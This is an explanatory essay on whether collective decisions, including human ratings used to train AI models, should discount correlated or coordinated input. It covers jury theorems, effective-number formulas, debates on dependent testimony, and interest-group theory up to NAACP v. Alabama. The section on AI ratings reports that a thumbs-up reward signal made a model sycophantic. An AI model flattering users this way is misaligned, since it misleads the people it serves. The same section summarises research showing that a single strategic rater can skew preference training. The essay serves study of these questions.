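# Whether collective decisions should discount correlated or coordinated input

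## What it means to discount similar input

Aggregation means turning the input of many people into one result, such as a decision, a score or a trained model. Election officials aggregate votes, regulators aggregate comments, and AI companies aggregate ratings. Most such systems give every participant the same weight. Some proposals instead apply a discount, which means giving a person's input less weight because it resembles, or is connected with, the input of others. A discount can protect a result against copied or faked support, but it can also penalize people for agreeing with each other or for organizing.

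Suppose that 1,000 people rate the answers of an AI model that they all share. For a question about living with a chronic illness, they choose between two answers, A and B. Three hundred of the raters belong to a patients' association, which sent its members suggested ratings in favor of A, and they all choose A. Of the other 700, 280 choose A and 420 choose B. A wins by 580 to 420 if each member's rating counts in full, but loses by 281 to 420 if the 300 ratings count as one. A designer could also give the members a combined weight somewhere in between, in which case A wins only if they count for more than 140 ordinary raters.

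Companies do train on ratings like these. For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later said that this and several other changes may together have made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Training rarely works by a simple majority on each question, but the comparison with voting is standard. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) treats the human annotators as voters, the model's possible answers as alternatives and the training method as the voting rule. The stakes are higher than with a music or video recommender, which can give each user something different. According to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), today's language models mostly learn from all users collectively, so the association's members cannot have A while everyone else keeps B.

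### Why the 300 ratings might be alike

Someone who saw only the 300 identical ratings, and didn't know about the association, could explain them in several ways. The raters might have common interests or experience. For example, patients who tried what B recommends and got worse will prefer A even if they have never spoken to each other. The raters might share a source of information, such as a newspaper article about a drug trial, in which case they are all right or all wrong. They might have organized openly, as they did here. Or one actor might be posing as many, using a script and 300 accounts.

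All of these cases produce correlated input, which tends to agree more often than it would if people had formed it independently, whatever the reason. The association's ratings are also coordinated input, which agrees because people acted together or at someone's request. The owner of the 300 accounts produced fabricated input, which is presented as coming from someone who neither wrote nor authorized it, or who does not exist.

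Members of real groups give similar input for different reasons. One member of the association follows the suggestion because she trusts its medical adviser, another would have picked A anyway, and a third never read either answer. Groups also vary in how organized they are. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, distinguishes central control, as in a network of automated accounts with one operator, from decentralized organization, as when small investors on Reddit coordinated over GameStop shares in January 2021. Sometimes there is no organization at all, as when a hashtag spreads because people copy what they see.

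The data alone often look the same in all these cases. Statisticians met this problem early, in research on whether friends influence each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two standard complications. People who are already similar tend to become friends (homophily), and friends tend to live in the same surroundings. Two students who met because both were recently injured may both change weight, and an observer could conclude that one had influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that researchers generally cannot distinguish shared traits from mutual influence without strong assumptions about the social process or about how completely they have measured people's traits.

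Research on social media has met the same problem. Software is fairly good at finding accounts that act alike, but *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports only limited success in separating authentic coordination from inauthentic. Mannocci and colleagues say this is because authenticity is a property of the people behind the actions, and only the actions are visible.

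In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested how well a classifier could tell state-linked Twitter campaigns from ordinary communities. They trained it on ten campaigns and four communities, using patterns such as two accounts posting the same hashtag within a minute. When the test used campaigns and communities that the classifier had already seen, 98.5% of its alarms were correct. With unfamiliar ones, the figure fell to about 60% in the version that performed best overall. One of the days it most often got wrong was when members of the US Congress were reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address. The mistake is understandable, since members share interests, had all just heard the same speech and belong to parties that coordinate openly.

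Similar text is also a poor guide to which participants are legitimate. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, sorted 1,988 editors of Wikipedia pages about Ukraine into 176 clusters, or sets of participants that a system treats as similar or connected. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) found the method useful for grouping accounts that made similar edits. But most clusters reflected a page or a topic, and the method did not reliably separate legitimate editors from illegitimate ones.

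So finding out why the 300 agree requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as when the accounts opened, who controls them, and what the association wrote to its members. IFTAS's *Sock Puppet*, guidance for online moderators, warns that friends and people with strong shared interests naturally agree, and advises moderators to look for signs of one deceptive actor behind several personas before accusing anyone. Such signs can mislead. Mannocci and colleagues point out that researchers often use automation as a proxy for inauthenticity, although some automated accounts openly identify themselves as automated and many deceivers post manually.

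### What the count is for

Even a designer who knew the full story of the 300 could not say how much they should count without knowing what the aggregation is for.

When the purpose is to find a correct answer, similarity matters because a copied judgment adds no new evidence. This is the setting of jury theorems, which are mathematical results about how often majorities are right and presuppose that one alternative is objectively correct (Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*). Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) observe in *Independent Opinions?* that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. If all 300 members copied the association's medical adviser, their ratings are evidence only of what the adviser thinks.

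Agreement by itself does not prove copying, however. Competent people agree largely because they are responding to the same facts, so a rule that discounted all agreement would discard the evidence it was meant to protect. Agreement is suspect when it comes from a common cause other than the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunny weather that puts a whole jury in a forgiving mood; for the raters, the common cause could be an error in that newspaper article. By contrast, if 300 patients each tried the treatment, their reports may match closely and still amount to close to 300 separate observations.

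If the purpose is to give each person an equal say, similarity is no reason to reduce anyone's weight, because each of the 300 has to live with the model. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that when interests conflict, a legislature should represent each affected group in proportion to its numbers, and the same reasoning applies here. Under this principle, a person who runs fabricated accounts still gets only one vote.

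*Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* gives a formal test for this kind of equality. A voting rule is egalitarian if two voters can exchange preferences without changing the result. A discount based on the association's membership list fails this test because the totals change when a member who chose A swaps ratings with an outsider who chose B. A discount computed from the ratings alone would pass, since it does not depend on anyone's identity. It would still give each person in a large, like-minded group less weight than a person with unusual views, so passing the test does not settle whether people have an equal say.

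Agreement within a group can be a reason to give its representative *more* weight. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) ask how heavily a district's representative should count if the aim is the greatest total benefit to citizens. Suppose one district has three people and the others have one person each, with a weight of 1. If the three form their preferences independently, their representative should get a weight of 1.5, because the majority is usually two against one, so following it brings only a small net benefit. If the three always agree, the right weight is 3. The result applies to representatives who vote for a whole group, and it assumes that the members' preferences are genuine. It would support a heavy weight for a single vote cast by the association only if the 300 really want A, which the suggested ratings make hard to know.

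If the purpose is to collect arguments, similarity matters because the three-hundredth statement of an objection adds nothing to the first. Mansbridge accepts in theory that deliberation seems to need only one speaker for each perspective, but in practice she wants more. Members of a disadvantaged group develop ideas together and may need company before they voice an unpopular view. They also have to spread across the committees that shape policy, and they disagree among themselves. Three hundred written comments from patients might mention thirty different side effects, while three hundred clicks on A contain no arguments.

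The ratings in the example serve more than one of these purposes. The stated aim of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* is a model that fits the values of the general population, which suggests giving each person an equal say. But a question about a drug dose has a correct answer, and a click does not show whether the rater thought B was false or just unkind.

### Why a limit on each person does not limit a group

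Designers of rating systems have good reason to limit what any single participant can do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, with existing methods, one strategic rater can in the worst case make the trained result arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about some feature of the answers that nobody cares about.

One remedy is to cap each voter's influence. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) defines a property called Lipschitz resilience, under which discarding any one voter's input moves no score by more than a fixed amount L. If L is a thousandth of the rating scale, discarding the input of a group of 300 voters could still move a score by up to three tenths of the scale, even though each voter stays within the cap. *Solidago* (2022), which describes the scoring method of the rating platform Tournesol, sets a limit proportional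 to voting rights, which adds up across a group in the same way. One person with 300 accounts gets the same benefit, unless the platform checks who its users are.

Groups can also gain by agreeing beforehand how to vote, even if nobody casts a stronger ballot. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) gives an example with two voters and three alternatives. One voter values the alternatives at 1, 1 and −2, and the other at 1, −2 and 1. They both like the first but disagree about the other two, and their honest ballots add up to 2, −1 and −1. If both instead submit 2, −1 and −1, the total doubles to 4, −2 and −2. Each new ballot has the same three magnitudes as the honest one, in a different order and with the signs reversed. The paper calls this collusion and says that in politics it "corresponds to forming a political party."

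*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) concludes that most voting mechanisms allow collusion, to different degrees, and names secrecy as the main defense. If no member can prove how she rated, the association can suggest ratings but cannot enforce them. Secrecy does not stop members from following the suggestion because they agree with it, and it is not obvious that anything should.

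One can measure, at least in principle, whether a group gets more than its share of influence. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) does so for users who organize to promote a song, dividing the gain in the song's exposure by the fraction of users who took part. A result of 0 means the effort had no effect, 1 means proportional influence, and anything higher means disproportionate influence. The association makes up 30% of the raters. If its campaign raised the share of A-style answers from 40% to 70%, the gain is 30 percentage points and the measure equals 1. A rise from 40% to 100% would give 2. The starting figure is hard to establish because it requires knowing what the members would have done without the campaign.

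Restricting groups also restricts coordination that many people regard as legitimate. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) presents users' coordination of their data to steer a model as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices. Patients who organize openly are also using rights of association that democracies protect for good reasons.

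### What a system can do with the 300

The possible responses run from full weight to none. In the example they produce these totals:

| Response | Treatment of the 300 ratings | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full | Each rating keeps its weight of 1 | 580 | 420 |
| Label | Each keeps its weight, with a note about the association's suggestion | 580 | 420 |
| Discount | Each gets a reduced weight, here one half | 430 | 420 |
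| Count once | All 300 together get a weight of 1 | 281 | 420 |
| Exclude | The ratings get no weight | 280 | 420 |

Counting similar input in full makes sense when the aim is to give people an equal say, provided that the 300 people exist. Labeling the input as similar leaves whoever reads the result to judge how much it should count. That can work for an official reading comments, but a training algorithm can't use a label until somebody converts it into a number, which turns the label into a discount.

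The result can depend on the size of the discount. At half weight A wins by ten, but at four tenths it loses by twenty. When a question has a correct answer, a principled way to choose the size is to estimate the effective number, which is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. No such calculation is available when the aim is to give members an equal say, because their claim to be counted doesn't depend on the information they bring.

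When 300 people copy one judgment or repeat one argument, it makes sense to count it once. Excluding input altogether best suits fabricated input, though some communities exclude more than that. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy covers people who create extra accounts and people who persuade friends or colleagues to register to support one side of a dispute. Under this policy, Wikipedia can block real recruits as well as fake accounts.

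A system has to identify the 300 members before it can discount their input, count it once or exclude it, and both obvious methods fail in the example. Relying on the association's published suggestion would miss a group that made the same arrangement in private messages. The ratings show only that 580 people chose A, which doesn't distinguish the 300 members from the 280 others. Asking more questions would help a little, since members would probably agree with each other on many of them, but patients with the same illness who have never heard of the association would probably agree on many of them too.

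## The Condorcet jury theorem when opinions are correlated

When a question has a correct answer, the classic argument for asking many people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two alternatives by majority vote, where one alternative is correct however people vote. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. He also assumed that the voters are independent, so that learning that one of them was wrong does not change the probability that another was. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

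P(n) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. The theorem states that P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

The second half follows from the law of large numbers, since in a big enough group the share of correct votes settles close to p, which is above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if each voter is right with probability 0.51, a majority of 100,000 voters is right with probability 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, since no real electorate is that reliable.

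Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that large groups still approach certainty of a correct majority decision when voters differ in ability, provided that the average probability of being right stays above one half. The assumption that votes are independent is much harder to defend. In *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, Kaniovski examined votes in the US Supreme Court under Chief Justices Warren and Rehnquist and concluded that the evidence overwhelmingly refutes it.

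Preventing voters from talking to each other would not make their opinions independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart while they think. The economists still read the same bank balance sheets and use the same theories about credit markets. If the balance sheets are misleading, most of the panel will be wrong.

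### Five jurors, three of whom agree

If five jurors are independent and each is right with probability 0.7, exactly three are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360, and all five with probability 0.168. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.837 and is wrong little more than half as often as a single juror.

Now suppose that three of the five jurors repeat one opinion, which is right with probability 0.7. Those three always form a majority, so the other two votes never affect the verdict, and the jury is right with probability 0.7. If the court counts the three as one vote, the jury in effect has three independent jurors, and its accuracy rises to 0.784.

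Suppose instead that the three agree because they deliberated, found each other's mistakes, and now hold a common opinion that is right with probability 0.9. Counting all three votes gives them a majority, so the jury is also right with probability 0.9. Counting them as one vote lets the other two jurors outvote them, which lowers the jury's accuracy to 0.868.

| How the three reach their votes | Counted as three | Counted as one |
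|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right with probability 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.819 |
| By repeating one opinion, right with probability 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 |
| By deliberating, jointly right with probability 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.868 |

In the top row, "counted as one" means that the three cast a single vote for whatever most of them think. The discount hurts there, but by less than it helps in the middle row. A court that thought these two cases equally likely would do better to apply the discount. If deliberation was also a serious possibility, the court would have to compare how likely each case was.

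The best weight for the three depends on how accurate their shared opinion is. Haret (2024), in *Beyond the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, credits Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman with the result that a weighted vote is the most accurate. For independent voters, the right weight is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. An ordinary juror, with p = 0.7, gets a weight of 0.85, and the deliberating trio's shared opinion, with p = 0.9, gets 2.20. The trio should therefore count for about 2.6 ordinary jurors, enough to outvote the other two. It should win against those two whenever its opinion is right with probability above 0.845, which is the probability that two independent jurors are right when they agree.

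This calculation does not include the size of the group, so an opinion shared by 300 people deserves no more weight than an equally accurate opinion shared by three. A larger group helps only if its size made the opinion more accurate, for example because 300 people had more chances to notice an error. The same formula gives a negative weight to anyone who is usually wrong, so their vote for A counts in favor of B. Haret remarks that this may conflict with democratic ideals.

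### The effective number for averaged ratings

Suppose that raters give numerical scores, such as marks out of ten for an answer's accuracy, and that the system averages them. Each score equals the true value plus an error. Assume that the errors average out to zero, that each has variance v (the average squared size of the error), and that any two have correlation r. The variance of the average of n scores is then

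(1/n²) × [n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent scores has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula also holds when some pairs of raters are more correlated than others, as long as r is the average correlation over all pairs. A proof in Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) uses a more general version of the variance calculation.

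For 300 people, the effective number of independent opinions is about 2 if the correlation r is 0.5, about 10 if r is 0.1, and about 75 if r is 0.01. It can never exceed 1/r, however many people take part. If r is 0.1, going from 300 people to 1,000 raises the effective number from 9.7 to 9.9, so the extra 700 people add about a fifth of one independent opinion.

A bloc of copied scores can make an average much less informative. If the 300 members of the patients' association in the earlier example all copy one score while the other 700 raters judge independently, the plain average of all 1,000 scores carries as much information as 11 independent scores. Counting the 300 as one raises that figure to 701. When people in different clusters make independent errors of the same typical size, the most accurate weighted average gives each cluster a total weight equal to its effective number. A cluster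 of 300 with an internal correlation of 0.1 would count as about ten people, so each member would get a weight of about 0.03.

The correlation in all of these formulas is between people's errors, not their votes, a distinction Pivato emphasizes. Two perfectly reliable voters always vote alike, but the covariance of their errors (a measure of how far they err in the same direction) is zero because they make no errors.

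Errors can also be negatively correlated, which makes a group more informative than an independent group of the same size. Two raters whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 provide as much information as four independent raters. Pivato therefore sees an advantage in opposing parties and adversarial trials, although he adds that errors shared within each faction might cancel the benefit. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, uses a related idea when it looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

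### Why majority votes are different

A group of voters is not necessarily as accurate as an independent jury whose size equals the group's effective number. When three of the five jurors repeat one opinion, the average correlation over the ten pairs is 0.3 and the effective number is 2.3. But the majority is exactly as accurate as one juror, because the two independent jurors never affect the result. If the jurors' opinions were averaged instead, those two would still affect the score.

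The correlation between pairs of jurors does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose two juries of three each hear 100 cases. In the first jury, all three members are right in 40 cases, exactly two are right in 45, and none is right in 15. In the second, all three are right in 55 cases and exactly one is right in the other 45. Assume that the members of each jury are the odd one out equally often. In both juries, every member is then right in 70 cases and any two members are both right in 55, so the pairwise correlation is the same, about 0.29. But the first jury's majority is right in 85 cases and the second's in only 55. The majority of three independent jurors, each right in 70 cases, would be right in about 78, so the first jury benefits from the way its members' votes are correlated.

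A correlated jury can be exactly as accurate as an independent one. Suppose all jurors are equally able and all pairs of jurors are equally correlated. In *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, Kaniovski (2009) proved that for any jury size, there are cases in which the pairwise correlation does not change the probability that the majority is right.

A definite answer requires an assumption about how votes vary together in groups of three or more jurors. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, assume that pairwise correlations describe all of the dependence. In their model, positive correlation always makes a competent jury less accurate. The five jurors' accuracy is 0.837 − 0.529c, where c is the correlation between each pair. At c = 0.1 it falls to 0.784, the same as for three independent jurors, and at c =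 0.3 it falls to 0.678, worse than one juror alone. The model suits committees better than electorates, because with n jurors a common correlation above 2/(n − 1) produces negative probabilities.

Kaniovski and Zaigraev also model jurors who learn over time while drifting toward consensus. With the paper's baseline settings, juries of three or five end up less accurate than one person who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can become more accurate.

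### When large correlated groups still succeed

Several theorems replace independence with a weaker condition. They reach different conclusions about large groups because they describe different sources of correlation.

Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong (1989) modeled a group with an opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgment. Suppose the leader is right with probability 0.7, and so is each voter's own judgment. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability (1 − π) × 0.7, which is above one half only if π is below about 0.29. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 1 if π is below that threshold, because the majority outvotes the leader's mistakes, but only 0.7 if π is above it, because the majority repeats them.

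In *To Lead or to be Led*, Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024) extended the result to several alternatives and to voters of unequal ability, some of whom may be malicious. They also calculated how many voters are enough to guarantee a given group accuracy. With two alternatives and an average voter accuracy of 0.7, their bound guarantees 95% group accuracy with 89 voters if influence is 0.1, and with about 2,400 if influence is 0.25, just below the threshold.

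In a large electorate, a bloc that always votes together has the same effect as a leader whose influence equals the bloc's share. The patients' association makes up 30% of the raters, so the other raters can correct its mistakes only if more than about 71% of them are right. In the earlier example, 60% of them chose B. If B was the correct answer, the association's error decided the result, and counting the association's ratings as a single rating would have corrected it.

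Leaders can also make their followers better informed. According to Pivato, David Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can improve a majority's reliability under certain conditions. Kaniovski and Zaigraev describe a model by Mulligan (2024) in which influence raises both competence and dependence, and unlimited influence is never best. Cato and Inoue show that Condorcet's theorem can fail even when the leader's opinions are reliable.

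A different approach is to limit correlation on average. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a large majority still approaches certainty if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato extends this to a wide class of rules that includes plurality votes, medians and averages. His theorem has three main conditions as the population grows:

- Each person's expected vote points to the correct answer.
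- The average variance of individual votes grows more slowly than the population.
- The average covariance between different people's errors shrinks to zero.

These conditions permit a lot of copying, as long as it stays local. If a country consists of households whose members always vote alike, the correlation within each household is perfect but the average over all pairs of citizens is close to zero. Pivato shows that the same holds for social networks in which people's errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts, provided that the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, even if a few people have enormous followings. In his model of discussion, people replace their opinions with weighted averages of each other's, which is also harmless if there is a fixed limit on any one person's total influence.

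A bloc that keeps a constant share of a growing population violates the covariance condition. Pivato acknowledges that a few media companies supplying most people's information might violate it too. He also warns that his network models leave out people's tendency to seek out friends who already agree with them.

Small average covariance is sufficient for success, but Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, show that it isn't necessary. They construct a large family of cases in which average covariance stays positive and the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, suppose voters are each right with probability 0.9 on half of all questions and 0.6 on the other half. Their successes have a correlation of 0.12 across questions because they all find the same questions easier. The effective number of independent voters therefore never exceeds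 about eight, however many people vote. But the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right on every question, because the share of correct votes settles near either 0.9 or 0.6, and both are above one half.

Adding voters can make a group less accurate when people are right less than half the time on some questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which each voter is right with probability 0.99 on easy questions and 0.49 on difficult ones, with the two kinds equally common. A single voter is right 74% of the time. But the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong on difficult questions, so the group's overall accuracy falls toward 50% as it grows. With 10,001 voters, it is about 51%.

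Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem that requires votes to be independent only after holding fixed the question and everything that influences several voters, such as shared evidence, theories or even the weather. They also assume that voters are competent more often than not, meaning that across questions a 0.6 chance of being right is at least as common as a 0.4 chance, 0.7 at least as common as 0.3, and so on. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches the share of questions that are easy, meaning that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Questions on which voters are equally likely to be right or wrong count half. If 80% of questions are easy and voters are more likely to be wrong on the rest, even an infinite electorate is right only 80% of the time.

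Ladha showed in 1993 that, under certain conditions, the majority in a group of statistically interchangeable voters is more reliable than a single member. Dietrich and Spiekermann generalize this result and correct it slightly, noting that in extreme cases the majority is only as reliable as a single member.

These results limit what a discount can achieve. When misleading evidence has reached everybody, giving some people less weight leaves the group just as misled. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, by Dietrich and List, studies the extreme case in which every juror relies on one body of evidence. Pivato summarizes the result as showing that a huge population can't be more reliable than the few sources its members all draw on. Better evidence would help, and so might education or discussion that turns difficult questions into easy ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann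 therefore reject the old worry that deliberation is dangerous because it makes votes more alike, since their framework judges deliberation by whether it makes people more likely to be right.

### Whether a dependent opinion adds evidence

Epistemologists have debated a version of the same problem in which one outsider must decide what to believe. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a student who cheats on a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally able classmates. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad give the other. The two-to-one majority seems a good reason to side with Beth and Chad until the student learns that Chad copied Beth.

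Many philosophers conclude that Chad's answer should then count for nothing. Adam Elga, whom Barnett quotes, calls it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should move people only to the extent that they consider it independent of those they have already counted. Thomas Kelly disagrees with Elga about how to respond to disagreement in general, but he agrees on this point and writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence."

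Jennifer Lackey (2013) rejects the principle. Chad may have checked Beth's reasoning before he copied it, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. If he did either, his agreement is a small piece of evidence for Beth's answer, and Anna's answer has no such support. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely Chad is to endorse a right answer than a wrong one. If Beth is right with probability 0.7, and Chad would endorse her answer 90% of the time if it was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong, his endorsement raises the probability that she is right to 0.78. If he had solved the problem independently, with the same ability as Beth, his agreement would have raised it to 0.84. If he would copy anything she wrote, it stays at 0.70.

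Lackey agrees that blind copying adds nothing, but explains this without any principle about dependence. She argues that someone who copies blindly is irrational, and so isn't the equal of the person copied. Barnett replies that this depends on what equality means. Chad is less rational than Beth, but he is exactly as accurate on this exam because he has all her answers. If accuracy is the standard, the outsider still needs a principle about dependence to explain why Chad's answer adds nothing.

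Barnett also gives a case in which nobody copies anyone else or is irrational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their own method without error. Dawn judges one chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An outsider should think the two answers about equally likely, because exactly one method has failed and neither fails more often than the other. The millions therefore count as one opinion, even though each of them looked at the chicken.

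This seems to refute the view that agreement is evidence merely because each person is competent and has looked for themselves. Barnett thinks the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether one could have predicted it. If someone who learns Beth's opinion can then predict Chad's with certainty, Chad's opinion adds no further evidence.

Agreement can still be valuable when it is predictable but not certain. Two independent experts who are each right 99% of the time will agree 98% of the time, mainly because both are usually right. When they agree, the probability of error falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. The strut-watchers, by contrast, would agree just as reliably when they were wrong. A discount should therefore depend on how likely people are to make the same mistake, and a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of that.

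### What the argument needs

All of these calculations assume that the question has a correct answer. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld applied Condorcet's theorem to Rousseau, who opposed factions and believed that voters could be mistaken about the general will. But if the 300 patients prefer A because it is kinder, their preference is not an error, so it cannot be correlated with anyone else's errors. Pivato concedes that real elections are rarely about purely factual questions.

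Even for a factual question, someone has to estimate the correlations. A thousand raters form 499,500 pairs, and the designer can identify errors only on questions whose answers are already known. The designer could include such questions as a test, but people who make the same mistakes about drug doses may not make the same mistakes about side effects. Using the overall rate of agreement instead would penalize accurate raters. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions, compared with 58% for two who are right 70% of the time, so the more accurate pair would be discounted more.

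Small errors in the estimated correlation greatly change how much a group counts. The 300 patients count as 75 people in an average if the designer puts the correlation among them at 0.01, but as ten if the designer puts it at 0.1. The patients could not contest being counted as ten without seeing the test questions and the other members' answers.

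## Whether interest groups should count at their full numbers

The jury theorems give no reason to discount the 300 patients if they differ from other users only in what they want from an AI model. In that case they are an interest group, people who share an aim and try to get others to act on it. Political writers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether people who organize this way get too much influence.

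### Why organizing might deserve full weight

James Madison addressed the problem in *The Federalist 10* (1787), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest is "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the community's interests. A government could prevent factions by abolishing liberty, which Madison thought worse than faction itself, or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which he thought impossible. He therefore proposed controlling the effects of faction rather than removing its causes.

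Madison thought ordinary voting was enough protection against a minority faction, because the majority can defeat it. The patients' association, with 300 of 1,000 ratings, is such a minority and cannot win unless at least 201 outsiders agree with it. Madison worried more about majorities, and his remedy was a large republic, which contains so many interests that a majority will rarely share a motive to oppress anyone.

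This remedy leaves every vote at full weight, but it depends partly on distance. Madison expected people spread over a large country to have trouble discovering their own strength and acting together, but an association that can email all its members has no such trouble. His confidence that a majority would outvote a minority also assumes that the majority takes part. If the model had 10,000 users and only 500 rated answers, the 300 members would win by themselves.

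Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), was more positive about organizing. He thought American minorities formed associations to show their numbers, which weakened the majority's moral authority, and to find the most persuasive arguments. His main example was a convention of more than 200 tariff opponents, who met in Philadelphia in 1831, debated for ten days and declared the tariff unconstitutional. In the second volume he added that tyranny would grow along with equality if citizens, who were weak individually, did not learn to act together.

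Tocqueville considered unlimited political association more dangerous than a free press, and believed that the 1831 convention had probably encouraged open revolt against the tariff the following year. But he also observed that secret societies were unknown where association was free. This observation is relevant to discounting groups that declare themselves, because a discount would give them a reason to stop doing so.

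In the twentieth century, American political scientists known as pluralists saw competition between groups as the way democracy normally works. Arthur Bentley, whose *The Process of Government* (1908) inspired many of them, described a town where a few owners of heavy wagons were damaging the roads. He expected the taxpayers to win eventually and make the owners fit wider tires, even if many taxpayers never heard of the dispute.

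David Truman gave two reasons to expect reasonably fair results. The economist Mancur Olson summarized both in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) before attacking them. First, people belong to several groups, so a manufacturers' association that asks for too high a tariff will alienate members who are also consumers. Second, if an organized interest goes too far, the people it harms will organize. Politicians know this, so even the possibility of a new group restrains existing ones.

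Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) described American government as rule by many minorities, whose preferences leaders have to consider because leaders compete for votes. Dahl thought it highly probable that "any active and legitimate group will make itself heard effectively" at some stage of a decision. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse 1982) objects that Dahl presented this as neutral description while plainly approving of it, and that his early theory relied on most citizens staying passive. Dahl's claim also does not cover groups that are inactive or that somebody has judged illegitimate.

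A more practical argument for full weight is that joining a group saves work. Suppose it takes ten hours to read the drug trials that bear on A and B. If 300 patients read them separately, they spend 3,000 hours. If they pay one adviser whom they trust, the job takes ten hours, or two minutes per member. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most citizens have little reason to study politics themselves, because one vote so rarely changes anything, and can rationally let others gather the information.

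Such shortcuts can work well. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia studied a 1988 California ballot with five competing insurance reform proposals. Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters. Ratings that follow an adviser may still add little evidence about a drug dose. But if the patients are trying to work out which answer serves them best, it is sensible for them to ask someone they trust, and they keep their full say when they do.

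### The membership list in *NAACP v. Alabama*

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from the state, on the ground that it had never registered as an out-of-state corporation. In the complaint he also mentioned its support for the Montgomery bus boycott and for Black students seeking admission to the state university. A state court ordered the NAACP to produce its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP eventually handed over nearly everything except the names of ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000.

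The US Supreme Court unanimously threw out the fine in 1958. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for the court that the association was "but the medium" through which members made their own views more effective. The NAACP had shown, and Alabama had not disputed, that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of violence. Harlan concluded that disclosure would probably drive members out and discourage others from joining, and that Alabama had no sufficient reason for wanting the names. Annenberg Classroom's *Court Protects 'Free Association' In NAACP Case* explains that the First Amendment does not mention a right of association, but the court treated it as a necessary extension of free speech and assembly.

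Discounting ratings by membership requires a list of members, which is what the NAACP refused to give Alabama. The organization had told the state how many members it had there, and Harlan saw no constitutional problem with that. A total would be enough for a label saying that 300 of the raters belong to a patients' association, but not for identifying which ratings to reduce. A designer who knew only the total could reduce A's score only by assuming that every member had rated and had followed the suggestion.

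A system that infers groups from similar ratings creates a list of each group's likely members, even if no group provides one. A list of accounts that rate like people with a particular illness might be as sensitive as a patient association's membership records.

The decision restrains only governments, so a private company could ask raters about their memberships without violating it. It also depended on the evidence of reprisals. Harlan distinguished the case from *Bryant v. Zimmerman* (1928), in which the court had let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership list, partly because of the Klan's record of violence. The right to keep a list private therefore depended in part on what judges thought of the group.

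### Who manages to organize

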